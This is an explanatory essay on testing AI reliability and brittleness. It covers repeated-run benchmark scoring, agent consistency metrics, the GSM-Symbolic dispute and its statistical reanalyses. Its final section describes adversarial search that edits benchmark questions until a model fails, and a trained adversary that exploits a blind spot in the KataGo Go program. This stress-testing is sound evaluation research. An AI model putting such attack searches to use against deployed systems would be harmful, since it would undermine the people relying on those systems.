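The researchers collected AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. For each skill, they wrote new questions, keeping only those that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. Each of these seed questions forms a family with three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six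 times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if the model gets all four prompts right in all four of its runs.

The top five models got 96 to 98% of prompts right in a single run, and each solved every family at least once. On average, these five solved only 85.8% of families every time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of prompts right in a single run and solving 92.4% of families every time. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7% of families every time, and the weakest model solved 18.6%. Across the 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the steadiest model to 80.1 for the least steady.

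Much of this gap follows from the scoring rule. A model that gets 97.8% of runs right, with errors falling at random, would get all 16 runs in a set right only 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). Astra does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, about ten (the remaining 7.6%). A user could therefore learn to avoid some of these failures, which would be impossible if they were scattered evenly.

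The family score doesn't show whether those failures come from wording or from chance. A model may fail a family because it always gets one of the variants wrong, or because it failed once by chance in 16 runs. A tester can distinguish these by comparing family pass^4 with pass^4 for single prompts. If nearly every prompt is one the model always solves or never solves, but families contain both kinds, differences between the variants cause the failures.

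Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Most of the prompts contain images, with 316 that do and 228 that are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). But prompts with images also produced at least roughly twice as many errors per prompt as text prompts. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

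The scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on easy questions in general. A panel of five models attempted each candidate seed question four times, and the researchers kept the question only if at least one of the 20 runs was wrong. A test of ordinary easy questions would almost certainly produce higher scores. The filter also lets in some questions by chance. If every panel model had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, there would be a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 runs.

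The choice of panel may also affect the ranking. The panel had two Google models, two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, so more of the questions may target weaknesses that Google's and Anthropic's models share with their predecessors. OpenAI's models took the top two places in single-run accuracy. The size of the panel's effect is unknown, but equal numbers from each company would have been fairer.

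Faisal reports that human raters got 90.8% of the seed questions right on one attempt, and the researchers had kept only seeds that at least three of four raters answered correctly. A person with that accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people probably repeat many of their mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a model that fails a family has not necessarily done worse than an average person would under the same rule.

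### Repeated runs of agents

Small differences between runs can matter more for agents, because an early choice affects every later step. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which later models have overtaken. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

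Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions.
- They made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, for example by returning an error or rejecting a login.
- They altered the tools' interfaces by changing names, date formats and the layout of the data.

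To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they calculate outcome consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2 + (2\hat p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With five runs, one failure lowers a task's contribution from 1 to 0.36, and two failures lower it to 0.04. An agent whose every run was a coin toss would still average about 0.2 per task, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result. This average depends on the number of runs, so scores based on different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

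Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than a combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own success. The reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

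Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation for part of this is that the outcome consistency formula gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task five times out of five, so weak models can score well. Anyone choosing an agent should read outcome consistency together with accuracy, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

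Paraphrasing separated the models more clearly than the other changes did. Some agents lost a good deal of accuracy when the instructions were reworded, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. But the robustness score, which is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, is biased towards showing a loss because it is capped at 1. Suppose wording has no effect, and an agent that scores 70% on the originals happens to score 66% on one set of paraphrases and 74% on another. The ratios are 0.94 and 1.06, but the cap reduces the second to 1, so the average is 0.97 and chance variation looks like a 3% loss. Leaving the ratio uncapped would avoid this.

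### When nearly every agent passes

Most agents scored close to the maximum under tool faults and altered interfaces. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but struggle with superficial rewording. How much this contrast shows depends on how closely the tests match in severity, because mild faults and demanding paraphrases would produce the same results even in agents equally sensitive to both.

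The faults may have been mild. If each tool call fails independently with a probability of 0.2, an agent that tries up to three times will succeed 99.2% of the time, so simply retrying would be enough. A real outage can last for hours, and a tool can also return a plausible but wrong answer without an error message, which retrying won't fix. The interface changes were of medium intensity, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

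A tester who gets near-perfect scores can make the change stronger until some agents begin to fail, as Golsefid did with mathematics problems. If agents still succeed when half of all tool calls fail, or when a tool stays down and they have to find another way to do the task, they are probably robust. If they start failing as soon as two consecutive calls fail, the original test was too easy. Even a perfect score on a modest number of random trials doesn't rule out rare failures.

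### What faulty tasks did to the scores

Faulty tasks affect these measures in different ways. An earlier check of τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results and compared those results with results on all 50.

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy substantially for all the agents. Their scores for safety and for predicting their own success also improved in almost every case. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

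Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness, and the formulas help explain why. An agent that fails an impossible task every time is perfectly consistent on it, so removing that task can lower the agent's overall consistency. Removing an ambiguous task can raise it, because the agent may interpret the task differently in each run. The robustness ratio may not change. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the sound tasks in their original wording and 72% after paraphrasing, and never solves a faulty one. Including the 24 faulty tasks roughly halves both percentages, but the ratio is 0.9 either way, so a steady robustness score is not evidence that a benchmark's tasks are sound.

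### Why variants of one item are not independent

Suppose a tester writes ten wordings of each of 100 items and runs each wording once, and the model gets 80% right. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval, which shows how far off the score could plausibly be, would be about 2.5 percentage points either side. But wordings of the same item share a subject and difficulty. If the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the 1,000 answers give no more information than 100 would, and the interval should be about 7.8 points either side.

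Most cases fall somewhere between. If each family has $m$ members and the marks within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ marks carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 544 prompts in families of four and a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 218. With a correlation of 1 it gives 136, the number of families.

A clustered interval allows for this without requiring the tester to know the correlation. It can be calculated with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. *Humanity's First Exam* used 10,000 samples and drew whole families, Rojas reports. In a bootstrap of this kind, a computer picks 136 families at random, allowing repeats, keeps every result from each, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the 10,000 scores form the interval. Drawing single prompts instead would treat prompts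 from the same family as independent evidence, and the interval would usually be too narrow.

Even with 136 families, the usual approximation gives a score of 92.4% an uncertainty of up to 4.5 points either side. A difference of two or three points between the top models on such a leaderboard may therefore be due to the choice of questions.

Brittleness testers usually want the difference between scores on originals and variants, rather than either score alone. For each item, the tester subtracts the success rate on the variants from the rate on the original, then treats these differences as the observations. Comparing each item with its own variants largely removes the effect of differences in difficulty between items. Suppose the losses on 100 items average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about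 1 point to a loss of about 9, and the tester can't yet rule out that rewording had no effect.

More runs won't help much if there are few items. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks produce 130 results but cover only 26 situations. If an agent reliably solves 70% of the tasks and reliably fails the rest, the interval for its success rate on similar tasks extends about 18 points either side of 70%, and running each task a hundred times wouldn't narrow it.

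## A worked case: the number-swapped school mathematics test

GSM-Symbolic tests for brittleness by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Researchers at Apple released it in October 2024 and took the results as evidence that language models do not reason formally. Other researchers have since reanalysed the scores, rerun the main test and rebuilt the part with the largest drops in score.

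### Turning 100 problems into 5,000

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set. In one, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The number of balls in the tube, which is what the question asks for, is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

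The researchers turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, plus rules for filling them in. In the template about toys, the blocks, animals and rings each get a random number between 5 and 100, the bouncy balls get one between 85 and 200, and the total must equal the sum of the four. A program can then write any number of variants and calculate the right answer to each.

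The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one variant of every original question. They checked ten variants per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Most were small open models, and four were from OpenAI. They gave each model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step.

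Changing the numbers in a problem changes the right answer but not the method, so a model that has learned the method should do as well on the new version as on the original, provided the new numbers are no harder to work with.

For a second test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. O1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

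The table shows accuracy in per cent for nine of the models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 ± 1.8 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 ± 1.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 ± 1.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 ± 2.0 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 ± 3.4 | 22.4 |
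| Gemma2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 ± 2.9 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 ± 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 ± 3.5 | 10.1 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that every model did worse on the number-swapped variants, based on a comparison with the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions. But Llama 3 8B Instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants than on the 100 questions the variants came from.

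They also changed names and numbers separately. Changing only the names did not lower scores in most cases. Gemma2 9B Instruct scored 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both.

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered scores far more than changing the numbers did. Worked examples rarely helped, even when the prompt contained eight solved variants of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning is fragile and "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logic.

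### How much should the scores vary?

Part of the argument rested on the spread between sets. Gemma2 9B's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues examined this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog of ICLR, the conference that published the paper. They asked how much spread to expect from a model that answers each question correctly with a fixed probability $p$. The number of right answers among $N$ questions then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of the score is

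$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For Gemma2 9B, with $p = 0.791$ and $N = 100$, this is 4.1 points. The observed figure was 3.0, so the scores varied less than this simple model predicts.

The simple model overestimates the spread because it treats all questions as equally hard. If an AI model solves variants of template $t$ with probability $p_t$, the variance of a set's score is the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$, divided by 100. Gemma2 9B's standard deviation of 3.0 points implies an average of about 0.089, while the total variance of its marks is $0.791 \times 0.209 = 0.165$. A little over half the variance therefore came from differences between variants of the same question, and the rest from differences between questions.

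In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who truly understands a question should get every variant right. On this view, a child who can do primary-school but not secondary-school mathematics will score 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind, so any spread in scores is a bad sign. They accept that people make slips too, but consider them very rare on such simple questions.

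Ivanova and colleagues are right that this much spread is normal for a model that fails occasionally, and Mirzadeh and colleagues are right that a model that always solved the same templates would show none. But a model can produce the same spread by sometimes adding wrongly or by sometimes misunderstanding the problem, so the spread is poor evidence of which fault the model has.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied more when problems had additional, relevant clauses, and suggested that pattern matching becomes harder as problems get longer. Part of the increase follows from the formula, because the standard deviation is larger when accuracy is closer to 50%, and Gemma2 9B's accuracy fell to 41.8% when each problem had two more clauses. But the observed standard deviation was 6.0 points, and 100 independent answers can't produce more than 5, so either the sets for the harder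 version had fewer questions or the failures were linked.

### Is the drop more than chance?

A score on 100 questions is itself uncertain. Ivanova and colleagues measured this with Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual approximation when a score is close to 0 or 100%. With an observed score $\hat p$ on $n$ questions and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

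Gemma2 9B answered 87 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2%. Its average on the variants, 79.1%, is just inside that interval.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a one-sample t-test, which asks whether the average of the 50 set scores differs from a fixed number. That treats the score on the originals as exact and makes tiny differences look certain. By this test o1-mini's 1.5-point improvement was also highly significant, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.)

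Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test instead, which allows for the uncertainty in both scores. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2. Llama 3 8B did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference.

Two of those four results are probably due to a mistake in the original table. In five pairs, a base model and its instruction-trained version are listed with exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B both belong to such pairs. When other researchers later reran the test, Gemma 7B's score barely changed and Llama 3 8B's fell.

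Fisher's test has the opposite weakness to the t-test. It can miss real drops because it treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions, so differences in difficulty between questions count as noise. Another way to check is to compare a model's score on the originals with the spread of its scores on the variant sets. Gemma2 9B's 87.0% on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the variant sets, which would be unusual for another variant set. GPT-4o's score on the originals is almost exactly its average on the variants.

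Testing the models as a group gives somewhat stronger evidence. Ivanova and colleagues took one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to fail together, and tested whether scores fell across the group. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. When the questions included the irrelevant clause, the p-value was 0.016 for both groups, the lowest this test can give with seven models. Each model also did significantly worse with the clause, so chance can't explain that drop.

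### Harder numbers

A real drop could still come from harder arithmetic. The template for the toy question can't generate the original question, which has 14 bouncy balls, because it requires at least 85. The total is 62 in the original and averages about 300 in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions, but here the check can't have included the ranges.

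To see how much this matters, Ivanova and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini additions of different lengths. From these they estimated its chance of getting each of the toy problem's three calculations right. With the template's ranges, the chance of getting all three right was

$$0.949 \times 0.941 \times 0.920 \approx 0.82$$

With smaller ranges that include the original values, it was about 0.87. The difference was 4.5 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's score on the whole test fell by 5.9. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

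The estimate does not establish that arithmetic explains three-quarters of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, because it comes from a single template and the others may have better number ranges. It also seems to overstate the model's arithmetic errors. It implies that Phi-3.5-mini would get 13% of such problems wrong through addition errors alone, even with the smaller numbers, yet the model got only 12% of the original questions wrong for any reason.

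Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked arithmetic themselves by extracting the calculations that Gemma2 9B wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical solution has four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about two points, a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop. Changing the names as well as the numbers lowered its score by another four points, and larger numbers can't explain that further drop.

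*LPDS* (2026), a robustness study published after the dispute, widens the lists of names and objects in the templates but keeps the original number ranges.

One way to avoid unfair templates is to write new questions and check that they resemble the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes this approach for GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Questions that look alike may still differ in difficulty, but this check might well have caught an odd question, such as one with a tube containing 150 bouncy balls.

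### Running the test again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the number-swapped test on 20 of the original open models. They analysed the results with a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates an overall effect while letting each template have its own difficulty. If $p_{ti}$ is the chance of a correct answer to version $i$ of template $t$, then

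$$\log\frac{p_{ti}}{1-p_{ti}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_{ti} + u_t$$

Here $v_{ti}$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random effect $u_t$ is high for an easy template and low for a hard one, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of changing a question after allowing for the template's difficulty. To estimate the uncertainty in $\beta_1$, the researchers refitted the model to 2,000 random samples of whole templates, for the same reason that testers use clustered intervals.

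Researchers usually report the effect as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a ratio of 1 means no change. Phi-2's ratio was 0.23. If it has an 80% chance of solving an original problem, its odds are 4 to 1. On a variant, the odds fall to 0.92 to 1, which is a chance of about 48%.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. Eight of the changes were significant at the 5% level. Twenty tests at that level should produce about one false alarm by chance, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop was still significant.

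That doesn't show the other models were steady. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score fell 7.1 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level because each template has only one original question. Drawing more variants would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 originals. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, which suggests a real, modest decline on these questions. But the models all answered questions from the same 100 templates, so harder numbers in a few templates could have lowered most of their scores.

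Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers had grown. They compared the whole numbers in the originals and the variants with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers below some threshold was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

Next they added the size of the numbers to the mixed model. They measured it by summing the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. The toy question has 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives 5.1. A variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238 gives 7.4. The table shows results for the eight models with significant drops, before and after this adjustment.

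| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Adjusted for number size | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
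| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for four of the eight cases. That is plausible for Phi-3.5-mini, whose ratio moved a good part of the way towards 1. But Gemma 2B's ratio hardly moved, from 0.42 to 0.49, and number size had no significant effect on that model. Its result crossed the threshold only because it was already close.

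The rerun also failed to reproduce many of the original scores. Gemma2 2B got 24% of the original questions right instead of 46%, and Llama 3 8B got 47.4% of the variants right instead of 74.6%. The copied entries in the original table probably explain some of these gaps. Długosz and colleagues suspect that different model versions or small differences in the prompt explain others.

### Different faults in different models

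To find out why these eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues retested them with four other prompt formats. Two reworded the solutions in the worked examples, and one of these used headings for the given quantities and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a short program, which a computer then ran.

Phi-2 scored 20 points lower on the variants than on the originals with the original prompt, and 17 points lower with the headings. When it wrote programs, its score didn't drop significantly, and in one of the two program formats it did slightly better on the variants. It seems to have set up most problems correctly and then calculated badly. A tester would be wrong to report that Phi-2 can't reason about new numbers, but its owner would still want to know about the calculation errors.

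Rewording the worked examples cut Llama 3 8B's score on the original problems from 55% to 21%, and adding the headings cut it to 16%. Many of its answers were empty. Długosz and colleagues compare the model, which had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem, to a person who does badly when doing two tasks at once.

Gemma2 9B and Mathstral lost significant accuracy only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers had little effect on them with that prompt. Długosz and colleagues attribute the two models' drops to patterns learned from training data. These two models fit the original explanation best, though extreme sensitivity to format would produce the same results.

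The paper suggests that Gemma 2B has trouble keeping track of which value belongs to which object, because its drop in score on the variants disappeared when the examples listed the quantities under headings. The evidence is thin. Compared with the plain reworded prompt, the headings raised its score on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%.

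A single wrong answer can contain more than one kind of mistake. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 attempted the toy problem with 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total. It made an arithmetic mistake when it added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning mistake by subtracting 238 from that sum, getting −80 and declaring that the question contained an error. Marking the answer only as right or wrong would not record either kind of mistake.

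### Rebuilding the irrelevant-clause test

Harder numbers can't explain the losses on the irrelevant-clause version, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. But the clauses may have been unclear, since a reader might reasonably assume that five small kiwis would be mentioned only if they affected the answer.

The three published examples differ in how clearly the models' answers are wrong. In one, Liam buys school supplies, and the question gives what they "now" cost and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. O1-preview took 10% off, which is plainly wrong. In another, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models subtracted the donated items, which is somewhat defensible because of the word "if".

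Apple released the number-swapped questions but not the ones with irrelevant clauses. Benjamin Sturgeon posted a substitute, built in 2026 for a replication, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Using the three published examples as a guide, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 number-swapped questions, ten from each template. Discarding malformed clauses left 945.

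GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. One of these was about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, when the customer was buying fewer. One of the rejected clauses was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which affects the score.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the test. On all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Sturgeon's explanation is that the models had sensibly guessed that the extra information mattered.

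This result is good evidence that unclear clauses can produce a large false alarm, but scores in the original test may have dropped for a different reason. A person writing the clauses might have produced fewer ambiguous ones than Claude did. Until Apple releases its questions, nobody outside the company can count how many were unfair.

The audit's labels depended on which model made them. Claude Opus also labelled the clauses and passed about 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and Cohen's kappa between the two was only 0.32. If that figure refers to the choice between keeping and discarding a clause, it implies that the models agreed on about 73% of clauses and that Claude kept nearly nine-tenths of those GPT-5.5 kept, so they differed mostly in strictness. The drops also disappeared with Claude's larger selection, so the finding doesn't depend on which model was right.

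A more serious objection applies to both auditors. Suppose language models share a tendency to use every number in a question. Such a model will subtract the small kiwis when it takes the test, and as an auditor it will flag the same clause as possibly relevant and discard the question. Only questions that don't trigger the tendency will remain, so the drop will vanish even if every discarded question was fair.

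The published examples suggest that this may have happened in some cases. The auditors accepted a clause about unpaid days off in an earlier month, because the question was about a later total. But they rejected one saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. Both clauses describe the past, and a careful person would probably ignore both.

People who haven't seen the models' answers should solve the 828 rejected questions. If they also use the extra numbers, the clauses are ambiguous, but if they ignore those numbers, the models are brittle and rejecting the questions hid it. None of the studies reports how people do on such questions.

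Two results from the original study also suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight worked examples, each with an irrelevant clause and a correct solution that ignored it. These examples should have shown a model confused by the wording that it could ignore such clauses. Yet Phi-3-medium's score fell from 29.4% to 22.6%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's stayed near 19%. Those were small models, so the examples might have helped stronger ones.

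### What the test supports

The number-swapped test found a real drop in Phi-2's accuracy, which remained statistically significant after the rerun and the correction for multiple tests. A few other small models probably lost accuracy too, partly because of bad arithmetic and reliance on familiar patterns. The claims that every model got worse and that nearly all the drops were statistically significant were false.

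Adding irrelevant clauses did lower scores, but nobody has shown how much of the drop was due to brittleness. Formal logic allows a cleaner test, because a program can prove that an added rule has no bearing on the answer. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested remained stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules. With 64, DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65%, while two other reasoning models still got everything right with 128. *QMFOL* (2026) reports small declines for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with up to 20 irrelevant rules, and larger declines for several other models. Lengthening the text without adding such rules did little harm.

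*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less accurate as irrelevant text becomes more similar to the question, even though they reason at greater length. A discount on a bulk order may therefore be too easy for models to ignore. The 117 audited questions are also too few to rule out an accuracy loss of several points.

We can't tell from the 2024 scores whether today's leading models are brittle at school mathematics. The critics who reran the number-swapped test used only the old open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the variants, so the test is unlikely to expose a weakness in a better model. The number-swapped questions and their templates have also been public for about two years, so a new model that does well on them may have been trained on them.

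## Searching for the inputs that break a system

A clean result on randomly chosen variants still leaves room for rare failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ trials succeed is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

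The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

The bound is looser if many of the trials reword the same items, because those trials are not independent. With 1,000 trials on only 100 items, the bound could be as high as 3%. The formula also covers only the kind of input the tester sampled. A thousand trials with typos and no failures give no bound on how often a system fails when someone rearranges the sentence.

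### How a search works

Instead of waiting for a failure to turn up, a tester can look for one. The tester makes a small change to the input, measures how close the system came to failing, keeps the change if it brought failure closer, and repeats. In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $A(x)$ is the set of changes the tester allows, $y$ is the right answer, and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the system $f$ gets closer to a wrong answer.

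*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this kind of search on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A program proposes an edit to the question or the instructions, such as a synonym, and rejects the edit if it changes the meaning or grammar too much. The program then checks the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D. If the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.90, and one synonym lowers this to 0.84 while another lowers it to 0.71, the program keeps the second synonym and edits that version further. It stops when a wrong letter has the highest probability or when it runs out of edits. Marking answers only as right or wrong wouldn't show which synonym to keep, because the model still answers correctly with either one.

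How precisely a tester can target the search depends on what they know about the system. With white-box access, the tester can use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage. With grey-box access, the tester can run the model on any input and read its probabilities, but can't see its internal numbers. With black-box access, the tester sees only the answers and may have to estimate probabilities from repeated runs.

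Searching also raises more false alarms than random testing. Suppose 1% of proposed edits accidentally spoil the question. A random sample of 100 variants will contain about one spoiled question, but a search that tries 200 edits on every item has an 87% chance of producing at least one on any given item, and it will tend to keep spoiled questions because they make the model fail. Random variation in the model's answers also causes false alarms. If a model gets an item right in 95% of runs whatever the wording, a tester who tries 50 edits once each has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester should therefore rerun each failing variant and have someone check that it is fair.

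### A simple pattern that beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known success of this method is in Go, a board game in which players capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

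The adversary started from random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires grey-box access. Since an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

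The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use. A sceptic could call this a technicality. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary.

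The new attacking program found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Without search, the version of KataGo with the passing rule lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), where it plays well above human level, it lost 95.7%. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo without the passing rule still lost 72% of 50 games.

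Amateurs far weaker than KataGo beat the adversary, so KataGo's losses to it fit the definition of brittleness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the flaw. Ordinary opponents probably had little reason to try the adversary's style, because it loses to competent people. Self-play doesn't help much in finding the flaw either, because the opponent shares it. A million normal games without such a loss would have been strong evidence that these losses are rare in normal games,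 but not that they are rare when an opponent tries to cause them.

### Three attempts to repair the flaw

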